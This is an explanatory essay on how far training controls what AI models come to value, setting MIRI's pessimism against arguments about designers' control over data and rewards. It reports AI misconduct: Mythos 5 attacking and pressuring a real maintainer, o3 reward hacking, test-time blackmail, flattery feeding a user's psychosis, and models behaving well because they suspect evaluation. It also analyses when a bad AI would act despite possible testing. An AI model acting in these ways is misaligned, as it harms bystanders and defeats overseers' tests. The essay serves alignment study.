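# How Much Control AI Designers Have over What Their Systems Come to Value

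## What it means for an AI to hold a value, and where designers can intervene

Large language models are programs that learn from enormous collections of writing to produce text and, increasingly, to carry out tasks on computers. The companies that build them want models that are honest, avoid harming people and follow legitimate instructions, even in situations nobody foresaw. Achieving this is a central problem of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Current models can explain what honesty requires about as well as an ethics textbook, so knowledge of human values is no longer the main obstacle. It is much less certain whether a model's explanation affects what it then does.

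A case from July 2026 shows that a model can judge an action harmful and still take it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation. They edited the summary the model uses to resume a long task, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when questioned separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds.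 But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where, if asked, the models said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

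METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a smaller and cleaner example. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer the scoring software had already computed and returned it. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks o3 reliably judged its shortcuts acceptable. METR allows that a model might treat such tasks as a game in which odd solutions count, but that is hard to reconcile with o3's answers about the graphics chip program.

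### When a value is hooked to motivation

In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith grants that an AI can know what honesty means without being motivated by it. A value is *hooked to motivation* when a model both represents it and acts on it, including in situations its training did not cover. The term makes no claim about feelings. It describes what a model can be relied on to do, so it can be tested, and the tests get harder in roughly this order:

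1. The model states the value correctly when asked.
2. It acts on the value in situations like those in its training.
3. It acts on the value in situations unlike those in its training.
4. It acts on the value when doing so costs it a goal that someone has given it.

A model's correct statements about values are weak evidence that it holds them. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared the values that models profess with the actions they choose, and found a substantial mismatch that varied with the model and the scenario. Anthropic faces the same problem with its constitution, a written statement of how its Claude models should behave and why. A model might learn to recite the document perfectly without changing how it behaves. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested for this in a set of experimental models. In their experiments,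 models that recalled the constitution better also did better on open-ended questions about values and on a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail. But the models answered differently when asked "what do you think" and "what does Claude think", which suggests that part of what they learned was about a character they had not fully taken on.

Good behavior in familiar cases can also be misleading. When Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas that closely resembled its blackmail test, the blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that the model still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

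Some tests check whether a model will act on a value when that means giving up a goal. Researchers give the model a strong goal, then an unethical way to reach it or to avoid a shutdown that would stop it from pursuing the goal. Mythos 5 failed an unplanned test of this kind when it pursued its assigned goal of completing a hacking challenge to the detriment of other people.

Even if a model passes every test, it may not hold the value, because it may have recognized that it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 may behave better partly because it reasons more often that it might be under evaluation. A model may also have learned something that coincides with the value, such as "do what a reviewer would approve of". A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* raises this objection to the more hopeful results, saying that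 nobody knows whether the model absorbed the ethical values or a proxy that went along with them in training. Testers can distinguish the value from the proxy only in situations where the two would lead to different actions, so new cases where following the value requires a sacrifice are better evidence than any number of familiar ones.

### What designers supply at each stage

A model is a network of simple computing units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that training adjusts these weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The standard procedure, gradient descent, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Designers choose what the model trains on and how to score it, and training then produces the weights, so nobody writes a value into them by hand.

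Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The designers supply text, and the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Training pushes down this quantity, the next-token loss:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, xₜ is the token that comes next in the text, and p is the probability the model gave it. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7, and one to which it gave one in a hundred adds about 4.6. The formula has no term for truth or kindness, so predicting a cruel remark correctly lowers the loss as much as predicting a generous one.

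The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data, which most companies keep private. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of its models stage by stage. The team cleaned a pool of about 9 trillion tokens and trained on up to 5.9 trillion. Building the base took roughly 47 of the 56 days spent on the larger model.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text in the voice the text calls for. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, describe it as a "mixture of personas" drawn from everyone who contributed to the data. It does not yet follow instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete, so a request for a recipe might produce more requests for recipes. Aydin and colleagues argue that the model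 nonetheless picks up initial values during pretraining, whichever ones the raw text happens to imply. Their paper proposes changes to pretraining but reports no experiments.

Midtraining uses the same formula as pretraining but a much smaller set of documents, which designers select or have other AI models write. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining amount, weighted toward mathematics, code and general knowledge, with some examples of instructions and worked reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues applied the same kind of training to values, giving base models synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and stories in which AIs behave well. (They call this synthetic document fine-tuning, though terminology in this area has not settled.) Such documents can change what a model knows and what it expects an AI character to do, but they do not turn it into an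 assistant. A model can learn from them that Claude is honest, but it still has to learn that it should answer as Claude.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to answer questions instead of continuing them. Designers collect example conversations containing the replies they want and train the model to reproduce those replies, usually with the same next-token loss as in pretraining, but computed only on the replies. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and supervised fine-tuning gives it form. Fine-tuning leaves most of that knowledge unchanged. Each example shows what to do in one case, but it may not give a reason that would settle the next case.

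In reinforcement learning, designers supply tasks and a way to score the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank pairs of answers and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. For mathematics and programming, software can often check the result directly. With either scoring method, training "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", as *What Broke & Why* puts it, so it reshapes what the model learned in earlier stages.

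A score also contains no information about why the designers chose it. If cheating earns full marks, training strengthens cheating, and METR suspects that o3 acquired its cheating habits this way. The designers decide what to reward, but may find out only later how the model earned the reward.

Designers can use one document at several of these points. Anthropic uses Claude's constitution, which is about 20,000 words long, in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode about the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues introduce it even earlier, through synthetic documents.

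A system prompt is a different kind of intervention because it doesn't change the model's weights. It is a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message, and its author is often a business that has built a product on someone else's model. In the formula above, the prompt changes the earlier tokens, x₁ and onward, on which the prediction depends, while θ stays fixed. It can make some of the model's learned behavior more likely and some less likely, but only while the prompt remains in the model's context.

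### How evolution shaped human motives

Much of the argument about whether any of this works began with a comparison to the one process known to have produced human values.

Natural selection acts on genes. A gene becomes more common when its effects help copies of it survive and reproduce, whether in the organism's own offspring or in those of relatives who share the gene. Biologists call an organism's combined success at spreading its genes in these two ways its inclusive genetic fitness. Selection works across generations and influences motives only indirectly, through the bodies and brains that genes help to build.

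Genes guide the rough layout of the human brain, its capacity to learn, and a set of inborn rewards and penalties, such as the pleasure of sweetness, the pain of injury and the comfort of company. Psychologists dispute how much more is innate, and some think people are born with fairly specific social motives, such as attachment to their own group. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* takes the view that genes cannot directly access most human concepts, because the genome is settled at conception, while the patterns of brain activity that stand for "fairness" or "my grandmother" form years later, out of experience. The essay leaves open two other possibilities, that the genome does access these concepts by a method AI designers could copy, or that it does so by one they could not.

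The rest comes from learning, as the brain changes its connections over a lifetime in response to prediction errors and rewards. A child who shares a toy and sees a parent's delight has some reason to share again. Culture adds language, stories, rules and examples, and people accept much of this without testing whether it serves them. An adult's refusal to cheat a stranger is therefore several steps removed from anything natural selection acted on, and the genes that contributed to it did not specify that rule.

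AI training has no exact counterpart to this arrangement, in which a slow process working on genes sets up a fast one working in brains. People who draw lessons from the comparison disagree about whether training is more like the slow process or the fast one. They want to know whether designers can use text, examples, rewards and instructions to connect chosen values to a model's motives firmly enough that the values hold in new situations and when acting on them requires a sacrifice. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods cannot do this, and that training will leave AIs with strange drives that happened to score well, much as selection for spreading genes produced people who use contraception. Their critics reply that designers, unlike evolution, choose both the data and the rewards, and can use that control to tie the values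 they want to what a model does. A third view is that today's models behave well mainly because they imitate the people who wrote their training text, and that this may not last once reinforcement learning shapes them more.

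## The case that training does not give an AI the values it was trained for

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began studying the dangers of very capable AI long before today's language models existed. Yudkowsky made the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons for pessimism. The two retold it for general readers in "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of their 2025 book.

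Their claim is about AIs much smarter than people. Yudkowsky would count alignment as solved if a powerful AI left any survivors, even without perfect values or proof of safety. He thinks current methods are not on course to achieve even this. He expects that researchers would find methods that work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but they would get no second attempt with an AI able to kill everyone.

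### The argument from evolution

1. Natural selection favored the ancestors of humans on one measure, how well they spread their genes.
2. Humans came to want other things, such as tasty food, sex and friendship. Once they could, many of them used contraception, which lets them have sex while defeating the measure.
3. So a process can make a mind perform very well on a measure without making it want what the measure tracks.
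4. Gradient descent is a process of this kind, because it adjusts an AI according to its results on a measure.
5. So an AI's good performance in training does not show that it wants what its designers trained it for. It may pursue something else when new options appear.

Yudkowsky and Soares think humans turned out this way because simple urges evolve more easily than a desire to spread one's genes. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, gives the example of a squirrel. To store nuts in order to have descendants, a squirrel would need to understand winter, hunger and mating, and how they connect. An urge to bury nuts keeps a much simpler animal alive, so the urge evolved instead. In a published chat with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky gave the example of rotten food. Evolution can easily produce an animal that dislikes eating it, but it is much harder to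 produce one that wants to spread its genes and knows from birth that rotten food gets in the way.

People have motives that once helped spread their genes. Sweetness used to be a good guide to nourishing food, but modern technology lets people enjoy the taste without the nourishment. One example is sucralose, a sweetener without calories. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains that, in the book's parallel, an AI trained to help people might end up with an odd inner preference. Given enough power, it might satisfy that preference best with something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

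Human motives also took a long time to separate from reproduction. By Yudkowsky's rough count, farming arrived 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human ability, and even farming did not separate them. Contraception and much else then came in one short burst. He expects a similar pattern with AI, in which a sharp gain in ability could make several safeguards fail at about the same time, after a long period when everything looked fine.

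This argument rests on a single case, human evolution. Yudkowsky acknowledges this but replies that it is the only case anyone has of an optimizing process producing general intelligence. One case is enough to establish premise 3, that such a gap between measure and motive can occur, but it can't show how often the gap occurs or that gradient descent resembles natural selection closely enough to support premise 4. One difference, which Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to attach motives to, whereas AIs will plausibly have concepts such as honesty early in their development.

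### Many motives fit the same behavior

Much of the argument does not depend on evolution, and this part is harder to dismiss. Alexander illustrated it to Yudkowsky with the example of a child punished for stealing, who could learn either not to steal or not to get caught. The punishments fit both lessons, since parents punish only the thefts they discover. Most children still acquire some real aversion to stealing, and Alexander asked why an AI would not.

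Yudkowsky answered that a child's brain is innately prepared to learn from a moral upbringing. He compared this to the way some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather. The cold triggers the growth, but the animal already has the instructions for it, and another species in the same cold may not grow any. If he is right, a moral upbringing works on humans because of what they are born with, and the same lessons might have a quite different effect on a neural network.

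The problem can be put more exactly. Write m(x) for what a model with motive m does in situation x, and L for the training loss. Then:

if m₁(x) = m₂(x) for every training situation x, then L(m₁) = L(m₂)

The loss depends only on what the model does, so when two motives lead to the same actions, it cannot favor one over the other. Which motive the model acquires depends on which is easier for gradient descent to reach, and the difference shows only in situations unlike those in training. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives an example from current AI, where the training data do not clearly distinguish helping people from getting them to say they were helped.

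Counting the motives that fit proves little, however, because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns more readily than complicated ones. A pessimist has to show that some wrong motive is at least as easy to learn as the right one. The MIRI essay contains such an argument. People who rate AI answers make predictable mistakes, so a model that aims at the raters' approval will score higher than one that aims at what the raters were trying to judge, because only the first gets credit for answers that fool them. The two motives then no longer have equal loss, and training favors the wrong one.

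Yudkowsky and Soares cite the flattery of recent models as an example of this. They argue that a model that wanted to help people would praise users when praise was useful and withhold it when a user was losing touch with reality. Some models kept flattering users even when this fed a psychosis. That is good evidence that approval and benefit diverge in new situations, but weaker evidence that training fails to produce the motives it rewards, because by their own account training had often rewarded flattery.

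Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that nobody had a general method for putting a particular motive into a network or for confirming that it was there, so designers could not settle the matter by looking inside the model and could only score its behavior. Behavior is weaker evidence of an AI's values the more capable the AI is, because an AI with other aims might behave well if it understands that its designers would otherwise retrain it. Another supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, warns that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not therefore 95 percent nice.

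In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object that Yudkowsky and Soares set aside the most direct evidence available, which is that millions of people use AIs every day in situations that training never covered and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. The objection is fair against anyone who counts bad behavior as confirmation but ignores good behavior. But the argument from many motives predicts that good behavior will sometimes break down in situations where the possible motives behind it would lead to different actions, and testers can check this on today's models. Mythos 5's attack on real people in July 2026 fits that prediction, and researchers have since trained models on identical demonstrations and obtained different values. Neither finding is strong evidence of how a far more capable AI would behave.

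### Why abilities might carry over better than values

Yudkowsky also claims that abilities generalize further than values, so an AI could keep its skills in a new situation but stop behaving well. His main reason is that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. If an AI has a false belief about how much load a bridge can bear, it will make bad predictions, its loss will rise, and gradient descent will change the parameters responsible. Training does not correct a wrong goal that leads to the same actions as the right one. For example, an AI that cares about approval and not about honesty can answer every training question honestly without increasing its loss.

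True beliefs also have to match the same world, so minds that learn well tend to agree about it. Goals don't have to match anything in this way. Many different sets of goals are coherent, and an AI could reflect on any of them for a long time without finding an error. Yudkowsky adds that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, a way of reasoning and planning that works on almost any problem, which is why brains that evolved to keep hunter-gatherers alive could also get people to the Moon. He knows of no equally simple core of good values that training could hit upon.

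The claim is limited, because training does correct a wrong goal whenever that goal leads to a bad score. Yudkowsky grants this, and told Alexander that developers could possibly train a human-level AI to do what they wanted if the situations it was used in exactly matched training, if nothing it did in training could cause a disaster, and if the loss captured everything they cared about. Alexander had asked about an AI rewarded for achievements in the video game Minecraft. Yudkowsky would expect its plans to match those achievements quite well, because any other aim that affected its play would lower its score, and training would gradually remove that aim.

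He denies that any task important enough to protect the world from other AIs meets those conditions. Designers cannot give an AI a real chance to seize power, see whether it takes the chance, and adjust the weights afterward, so its good behavior has to carry over from safe situations to dangerous ones it has never encountered.

How far what an AI learns in training has to carry over to unfamiliar situations depends partly on how designers proceed. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, suggests improving abilities and values together, with frequent stops to check the values, so that each step into the unfamiliar is small. This would help a good deal if abilities grow gradually and the checks work, but much less if abilities jump suddenly, as Yudkowsky expects, or if the AI behaves well only during the checks.

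### Barnett's challenge and the reply

Two years before the book appeared, Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models should already have made MIRI more hopeful. He divided the problem into specifying human values in a form a machine can use and getting an AI to care about those values. He said MIRI's researchers had long described both parts as hard.

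Yudkowsky used to illustrate the difficulty of specifying everything we want with a wish-granting machine. Someone asks it to get their mother away from a building, and it does so in a way that hurts her, because the wish left out everything else they want for her. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

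GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year, usually did what people meant, unlike the broom, and Barnett thought it could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. He considered it important that people could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and use the answer, since an AI could understand human values and still lie about them or stay silent. He expected that designers would soon be able to treat a model's answers as an adequate "human value function", a procedure for judging how good a described outcome is.

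Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgments. He said that getting a value into an AI's predictions is straightforward compared with getting it into the AI's preferences, which is the hard part. The complexity of human values matters, in his view, because all of it has to end up in the preferences. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine, which would be welcome but would not address the main difficulty. Another participant observed that a designer could just as well phone a stranger and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this would solve alignment.

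Both sides concede a fair amount. Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected AIs to lack an understanding of human values. He does not argue that GPT-4 cares about those values, and he says that specifying them is not a completely solved problem. He thinks MIRI's present arguments matter far more than whether its old ones were mistaken. Rob Bensinger acknowledged that neither he nor his MIRI colleague Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language at GPT-4's level before it could match people at science in general. He said this changed some of their models of AI.

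Barnett has the stronger case on the historical question. The broom fails because its instructions are badly specified and it follows them too faithfully, and MIRI did present such failures as a serious danger. But settling that question doesn't help with the problem of getting an AI to care about human values. Designers can get a better reward by using a model with good judgment to score another model's behavior, but the second model may still learn to want high scores. A richer understanding of human values doesn't automatically favor the right motive either. A model that understands kindness better also understands better what its raters will like, so the right motive becomes more likely only if it becomes easier to learn than the alternatives.

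### What the authors say about choosing the data

Unlike evolution, AI training has a designer, and *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* concludes that training is more like breeding dogs than like natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to answering this in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, where they consider a proposal to train AIs in simulated tribes, under the pressures that made humans kind. They doubt it would work, because biologists have no complete theory of how kindness evolved, and because evolution would almost certainly produce something other than kindness if it started over from jellyfish.

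They think gradient descent would make the result even less human. A genome is small, so genes that build real friends were a compact way to build people who seem friendly. A network with billions of weights has room to store friendly responses for a huge number of situations without any friendship behind them. They also think a model trained on human writing can learn to predict what people say about betraying a friend without sharing their feelings, just as it can learn to predict drunken talk without getting drunk. *Human Values Are Contingent* rejects the idea of raising an AI like a child, because human culture shaped brains that already responded with distress to another person's pain.

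This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants to recreate the conditions in which humans evolved, but most of the critics want to pick examples and rewards that favor particular values. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* addresses that proposal more directly. It argues that developers are in the position of natural selection rather than of an engineer, because they make an AI search blindly until it produces the behavior they asked for, without knowing what inside it is responsible. Choosing the data narrows the range of motives that could produce that behavior, but several may remain.

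A MIRI staff member, not speaking for the authors, answered the breeding comparison with the example of tigers. A tiger's prey are bad at telling orange from green, so orange fur hides the tiger from them, though humans see it easily. Designers may likewise miss a trait that none of their tests can detect.

*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* advises designers to avoid the human outcome by not rewarding AIs for bad actions. A commenter pointed to the same weakness, asking whether this amounted to saying "use the true reward function". Designers may not need a perfect reward function, since one with some errors could still favor the right motive over competing ones. But they do need to recognize bad actions reliably enough to avoid rewarding cheating and flattery, including in tasks where the AI knows more than they do.

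## The case that control over data and reward sets designers apart from evolution

In "AI is easy to control" (2023), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that developers have more control over their systems than natural selection had over brains. Evolution could change only the genome, and each brain then learned for a lifetime from whatever it happened to encounter. Developers can adjust every connection in a network, decide which actions to reward and choose what the network reads. The essay puts the risk that AI will cause human extinction at about 1 percent, not counting deliberate misuse. Other writers have extended the argument about control, mainly by claiming that AI-written text will let developers control systems much more strongly through the choice of data than they have so far.

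### Direct access to the weights

Parents and teachers work on a child's brain from the outside. They set examples, reward and punish, and sometimes get the opposite of what they wanted because the child rebels. Belrose and Pope find it striking how well these crude methods work. They argue that if someone could observe and modify everything in a brain, an algorithm could calculate exactly which changes to its connections would produce a desired change in behavior. Developers can do this with a neural network, which is why Belrose and Pope call it a "white box".

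The phrase caused a lot of confusion. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objected that having a network's weights is very different from understanding how it works inside. Pope replied in the comments that the argument has almost nothing to do with understanding, because an optimizer that can reach the weights controls a system better than one that can't, even if the person using it has no idea how the system works. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that everyone should drop the phrase and accept both facts. It might take decades to explain why a language model wrote "apple" and not "banana", but anyone who trains a model can run gradient descent on all of its weights, which nobody can do to a mouse.

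Belrose and Pope think this access protects against hidden motives. If an AI were secretly planning to kill its developers, they argue, gradient descent would tend to dismantle the plan, because the circuits supporting it could be used to improve the score instead. Byrnes replies that people can harbor a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. He suspects that the brain's learning rule is much cruder than gradient descent, and he expects future AIs to learn more like brains.

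For networks trained as they are today, the argument works well against plots that go unused during training, but not against a wrong motive that earns a high score. An AI that behaves well because it wants its raters' approval uses that motive throughout training, so gradient descent exerts no pressure to remove it.

Pope also argues about which motives networks learn most easily. Some pessimists think the simplest result of training is an AI with an arbitrary goal that works out, each time, that it should comply. Pope replies that networks compute in layers. A calculation that needs every layer can be arranged in only one way, while one that needs half of them fits in many places, so more settings of the weights produce the shorter calculation and training is more likely to find it. By this argument, training is more likely to produce an AI that just complies, because holding a goal, reasoning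 about training and then deciding to comply takes more steps.

If Pope is right about networks, that is evidence against elaborate schemers, but much weaker evidence against motives that are wrong but simple. A commenter on the essay imagined a model that knows its raters press a thumbs-up button when they are happy. Button presses and happiness always occur together during training, and "the button was pressed" may be about as simple an aim as "the person was happy".

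### Choosing the rewards

Belrose and Pope write, "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system." Evolution gave people inborn rewards but had no way to correct a child who began to learn the wrong thing from them. At most, it could alter the rewards slightly in later generations. Developers who see a model learning the wrong thing can change the reward, collect new examples and train it again.

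Noosphere89, a LessWrong author who wrote a point-by-point reply to *AGI Ruin*, adds that developers' training signals are far denser than evolution's. Natural selection depends on little about an organism's life beyond how many descendants it leaves, whereas in pretraining every token provides an error signal that gradient descent uses to adjust the model.

A commenter doubted that the difference was so large. It takes about fifty years to see how many grandchildren someone has and perhaps five months to train and assess an AI, a hundredfold difference in calendar time. AIs also read and write much faster than people, so they might fit a lifetime's thinking into those months. Noosphere89 answered that selection usually needs thousands of years to produce a noticeable trait, which would make the difference at least ten-thousandfold.

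Noosphere89 also argued that sparse rewards, such as one score at the end of a long task, do not work for building capable AI, so developers would have to use dense ones. But developers now often give a single score to a whole attempt at a mathematics or programming problem, and this works because the model already knows a great deal from pretraining. A single score can still go wrong, as in METR's graphics chip task, where o3 could get the right result by copying the answer.

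Designers' freedom to choose training cases may matter more than the density of their corrections. A million corrections that fit both the right motive and the wrong one favor the right motive no more than a single one does. But designers who suspect that a model wants approval can add cases in which approval and honesty conflict, and reward honesty. Evolution couldn't do this. Designers still have to think of the conflict and judge the answers correctly, which gets harder as models learn to do things their designers can't check.

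Belrose and Pope expect their controls to extend to AI that surpasses people, because each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next. Another commenter accepted this on the condition that each generation is aligned, in a strong sense, with its successor's overseers. An AI that does useful work only because developers monitor it closely could still turn on them during a task too hard for them to oversee, which would make its help unreliable for controlling anything smarter. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* similarly predicts that rewards will easily shape AIs up to some level of ability, but raises concerns about the AIs above it.

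### Writing the training data

Belrose and Pope say that developers have full control over an AI's "sensory environment". This is true in the sense that a model is pretrained only on the text developers give it, but they give it far more than anyone can read. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in May 2024 that synthetic data would solve this problem by giving developers control over a model's whole "life experience".

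In Millidge's account, developers use a strong model to write training text, spend extra computing power on improving and selecting the results, and train the next model on what remains. They know roughly how difficult and how good each document is because they designed the process that made it, so they can arrange the material into a curriculum. Companies also have a commercial reason to do this, because text showing the highest levels of human skill is scarce and models need more of it to keep improving. Millidge expected that models might eventually see real human writing only rarely, perhaps just in a final phase that prepares them for the real world.

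His case for safety rests on three claims, and any of them could fail without the others.

1. Designers can leave out unwanted knowledge. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, would then find nothing to unlock. To check this, researchers can remove a subject from the training data and try hard to get it out of the finished model.
2. Designers can show a model only the values they want, in a wide variety of circumstances, and it will act on them in new ones. Nobody could win it over to other values, because it would be unable to represent them. The check is to put the model in unfamiliar situations, including some in which a user argues for something else.
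3. Designers can raise and test a model in a simulated world close to the real one, and catch bad intentions before release. This works only if the model can't tell the difference.

The claim about knowledge is most plausible for specialized facts, such as the details of making a weapon. Millidge grants that someone could train the missing knowledge back in, but thinks this hardly matters because that person would already need to have it. A capable model might also work out some of it, or read it in a document a user supplies.

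Keeping other values out is harder. A model that helps people avoid fraud has to understand what fraudsters want and how they get it. Millidge accepts that his models would be "incredibly sheltered", but a model unable to represent bad values would probably be bad at noticing them in others. And if the models that write the training text learned from the internet, they may pass on some of what Millidge wants to keep out.

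Noosphere89 sees a further advantage in designers' control over the order in which a model learns. If designers supply text about values early in training, the model can acquire those values before it knows how to deceive anyone. That would help with the worry that a capable AI behaves well only to avoid retraining. For this to work, the early values must survive later training, including reinforcement learning, and the early text about values must not itself explain deception.

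Byrnes questions how much designers achieve by controlling inputs. A person can work out something important about string theory while staring into space, and an AI that thinks like this would reach conclusions its designers never gave it. Something similar already happens in reinforcement learning, where designers choose the tasks and the scores but the model produces the text it learns from. Belrose replies that developers can study this kind of learning by letting an AI learn in different test environments and seeing how it changes.

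Roger Dearnaley, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, has described what the data approach would require people to do. He wants to turn alignment from an engineering problem into one of ethics, policy, writing and editing. People would first decide how an AI that cares only about humanity's collective well-being should behave, including in awkward cases. Authors and journalists would write and debate a "golden set" of examples, which AI models would then use to produce, filter and rewrite about a quadrillion tokens. Developers would begin with a smaller collection, train models on it, and try to distinguish faults in the data from limits in the models' ability.

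Dearnaley suggests that the golden set might be 0.01 percent of the data. If he means 0.01 percent of a quadrillion tokens, the set would contain 100 billion tokens, or around 75 billion words. At 1,000 finished words a day, one writer would need about 300,000 working years to produce it. At $100,000 a year, the work would cost $30 billion, which is consistent with the tens of billions of dollars he talks about spending on human judgment. The documents about Claude's constitution that Kutasov and colleagues used are a tiny version of the same idea.

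Dearnaley's best argument is that editors can go back to a bad document as often as they like, and it won't adapt to get past them, whereas an AI that developers are trying to control in real time might. A critic objected that most of the difficulty lies in designing the process that writes the data. An AI much smarter than people will face moral questions that nobody has thought of, so the examples would have to teach it how to discover new ways of being good. The critic thought this required a mathematical way to recognize what any being is trying to do. Dearnaley called the first point "entirely fair" and doubted that anyone would find such a method within a few years. He has the more modest goal of an AI aligned well enough to help people align a slightly smarter one.

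### Why values might carry over better than abilities

The data approach is more likely to work if values generalize easily. Yudkowsky thinks abilities generalize further than values, and Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Millidge started from a conjecture, made in a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, that reward models usually generalize better than the models they train.

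Millidge argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Mathematicians can check a proof much more easily than find one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it. Adults seldom get into trouble by mistaking a terrible outcome for a good one. More often, they don't know what they want or can't achieve it. A judge can also be cautious when unsure by assuming that an unfamiliar outcome is bad, but an agent still has to find something that works.

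Human writing helps as well, because people love to discuss their values. A model that learns to predict this writing picks up the values along with everything else. Millidge takes the small size of many reward models as evidence. Some consist of a single layer on top of a large language model:

r(x) = w · h(x) + b

Here h(x) is the list of numbers that represents the text x inside the language model, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and r(x) is the reward. If a formula this simple can predict people's judgments, the language model must already have done most of the computation required. This is good evidence that large models represent what people approve of. It is weaker evidence that values themselves are simple, because the formula depends on the billions of weights that produce h(x).

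Millidge's comparison with proofs is also limited, because a proof checker applies fixed rules and people have no such rules for deciding whether a smarter AI's complicated plan will turn out well.

The larger difficulty is Yudkowsky's objection to Barnett. Millidge shows that an AI can probably judge new situations well, but Yudkowsky's claim is about what the AI will try to do. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* replies directly that training's preference for simple solutions helps an AI keep acting smart in new situations more than it helps it keep acting aligned. It also argues that the main obstacle isn't AIs getting confused about what their supervisors want.

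There is one design in which judging would lead to wanting. Suppose an AI considers possible plans a, predicts the outcome o(a) of each, and carries out the plan with the highest value:

a* = argmaxₐ V(o(a))

If designers install a good judge as V, the AI pursues what the judge approves of. Millidge says that getting an agent to plan this way is trivial. But he adds that real agents also have learned habits that bypass this planning, and that he does not fully understand how to instill values in those habits. Today's language models are mostly habitual, since their weights produce the next token without a separately installed V.

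The planning design has a weakness too, because a search for the highest value will also find plans that the judge overrates. Millidge acknowledges that this is a risk, especially when the AI is much more capable than its judge.

Mythos 5 gives some reason to doubt that good judgment will be enough. Its judgment carried over quite well to a situation its designers had not planned for, but its behavior did not.

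### Raising and testing models in simulated worlds

One of Yudkowsky's premises is that people get no second attempt with an AI able to kill everyone. In response, optimists such as Belrose and Pope point out that developers can run an AI through many simulated situations and reset its memory after each, so it can't adapt to the experiment as a person would.

Millidge would make the situations themselves deceptive by giving the AI a few chosen false beliefs during training. It might believe that certain software had a security hole that developers had in fact fixed, that certain companies would make any peptide (a short chain of amino acids) without checking the order, or that a working method for inspecting AI's internal workings had failed. An AI that wanted to seize power would act on one of these beliefs and reveal its intent. Noosphere89 concludes that people would get more than one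 try, because an AI seeking power would almost certainly not know whether it was being tested.

A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose an AI with bad aims gains G if it acts on them in the real world and loses C if it does so in a test. If it believes that it is in a test with probability p, acting is worthwhile when

(1 − p)G > pC, or p < G/(G + C)

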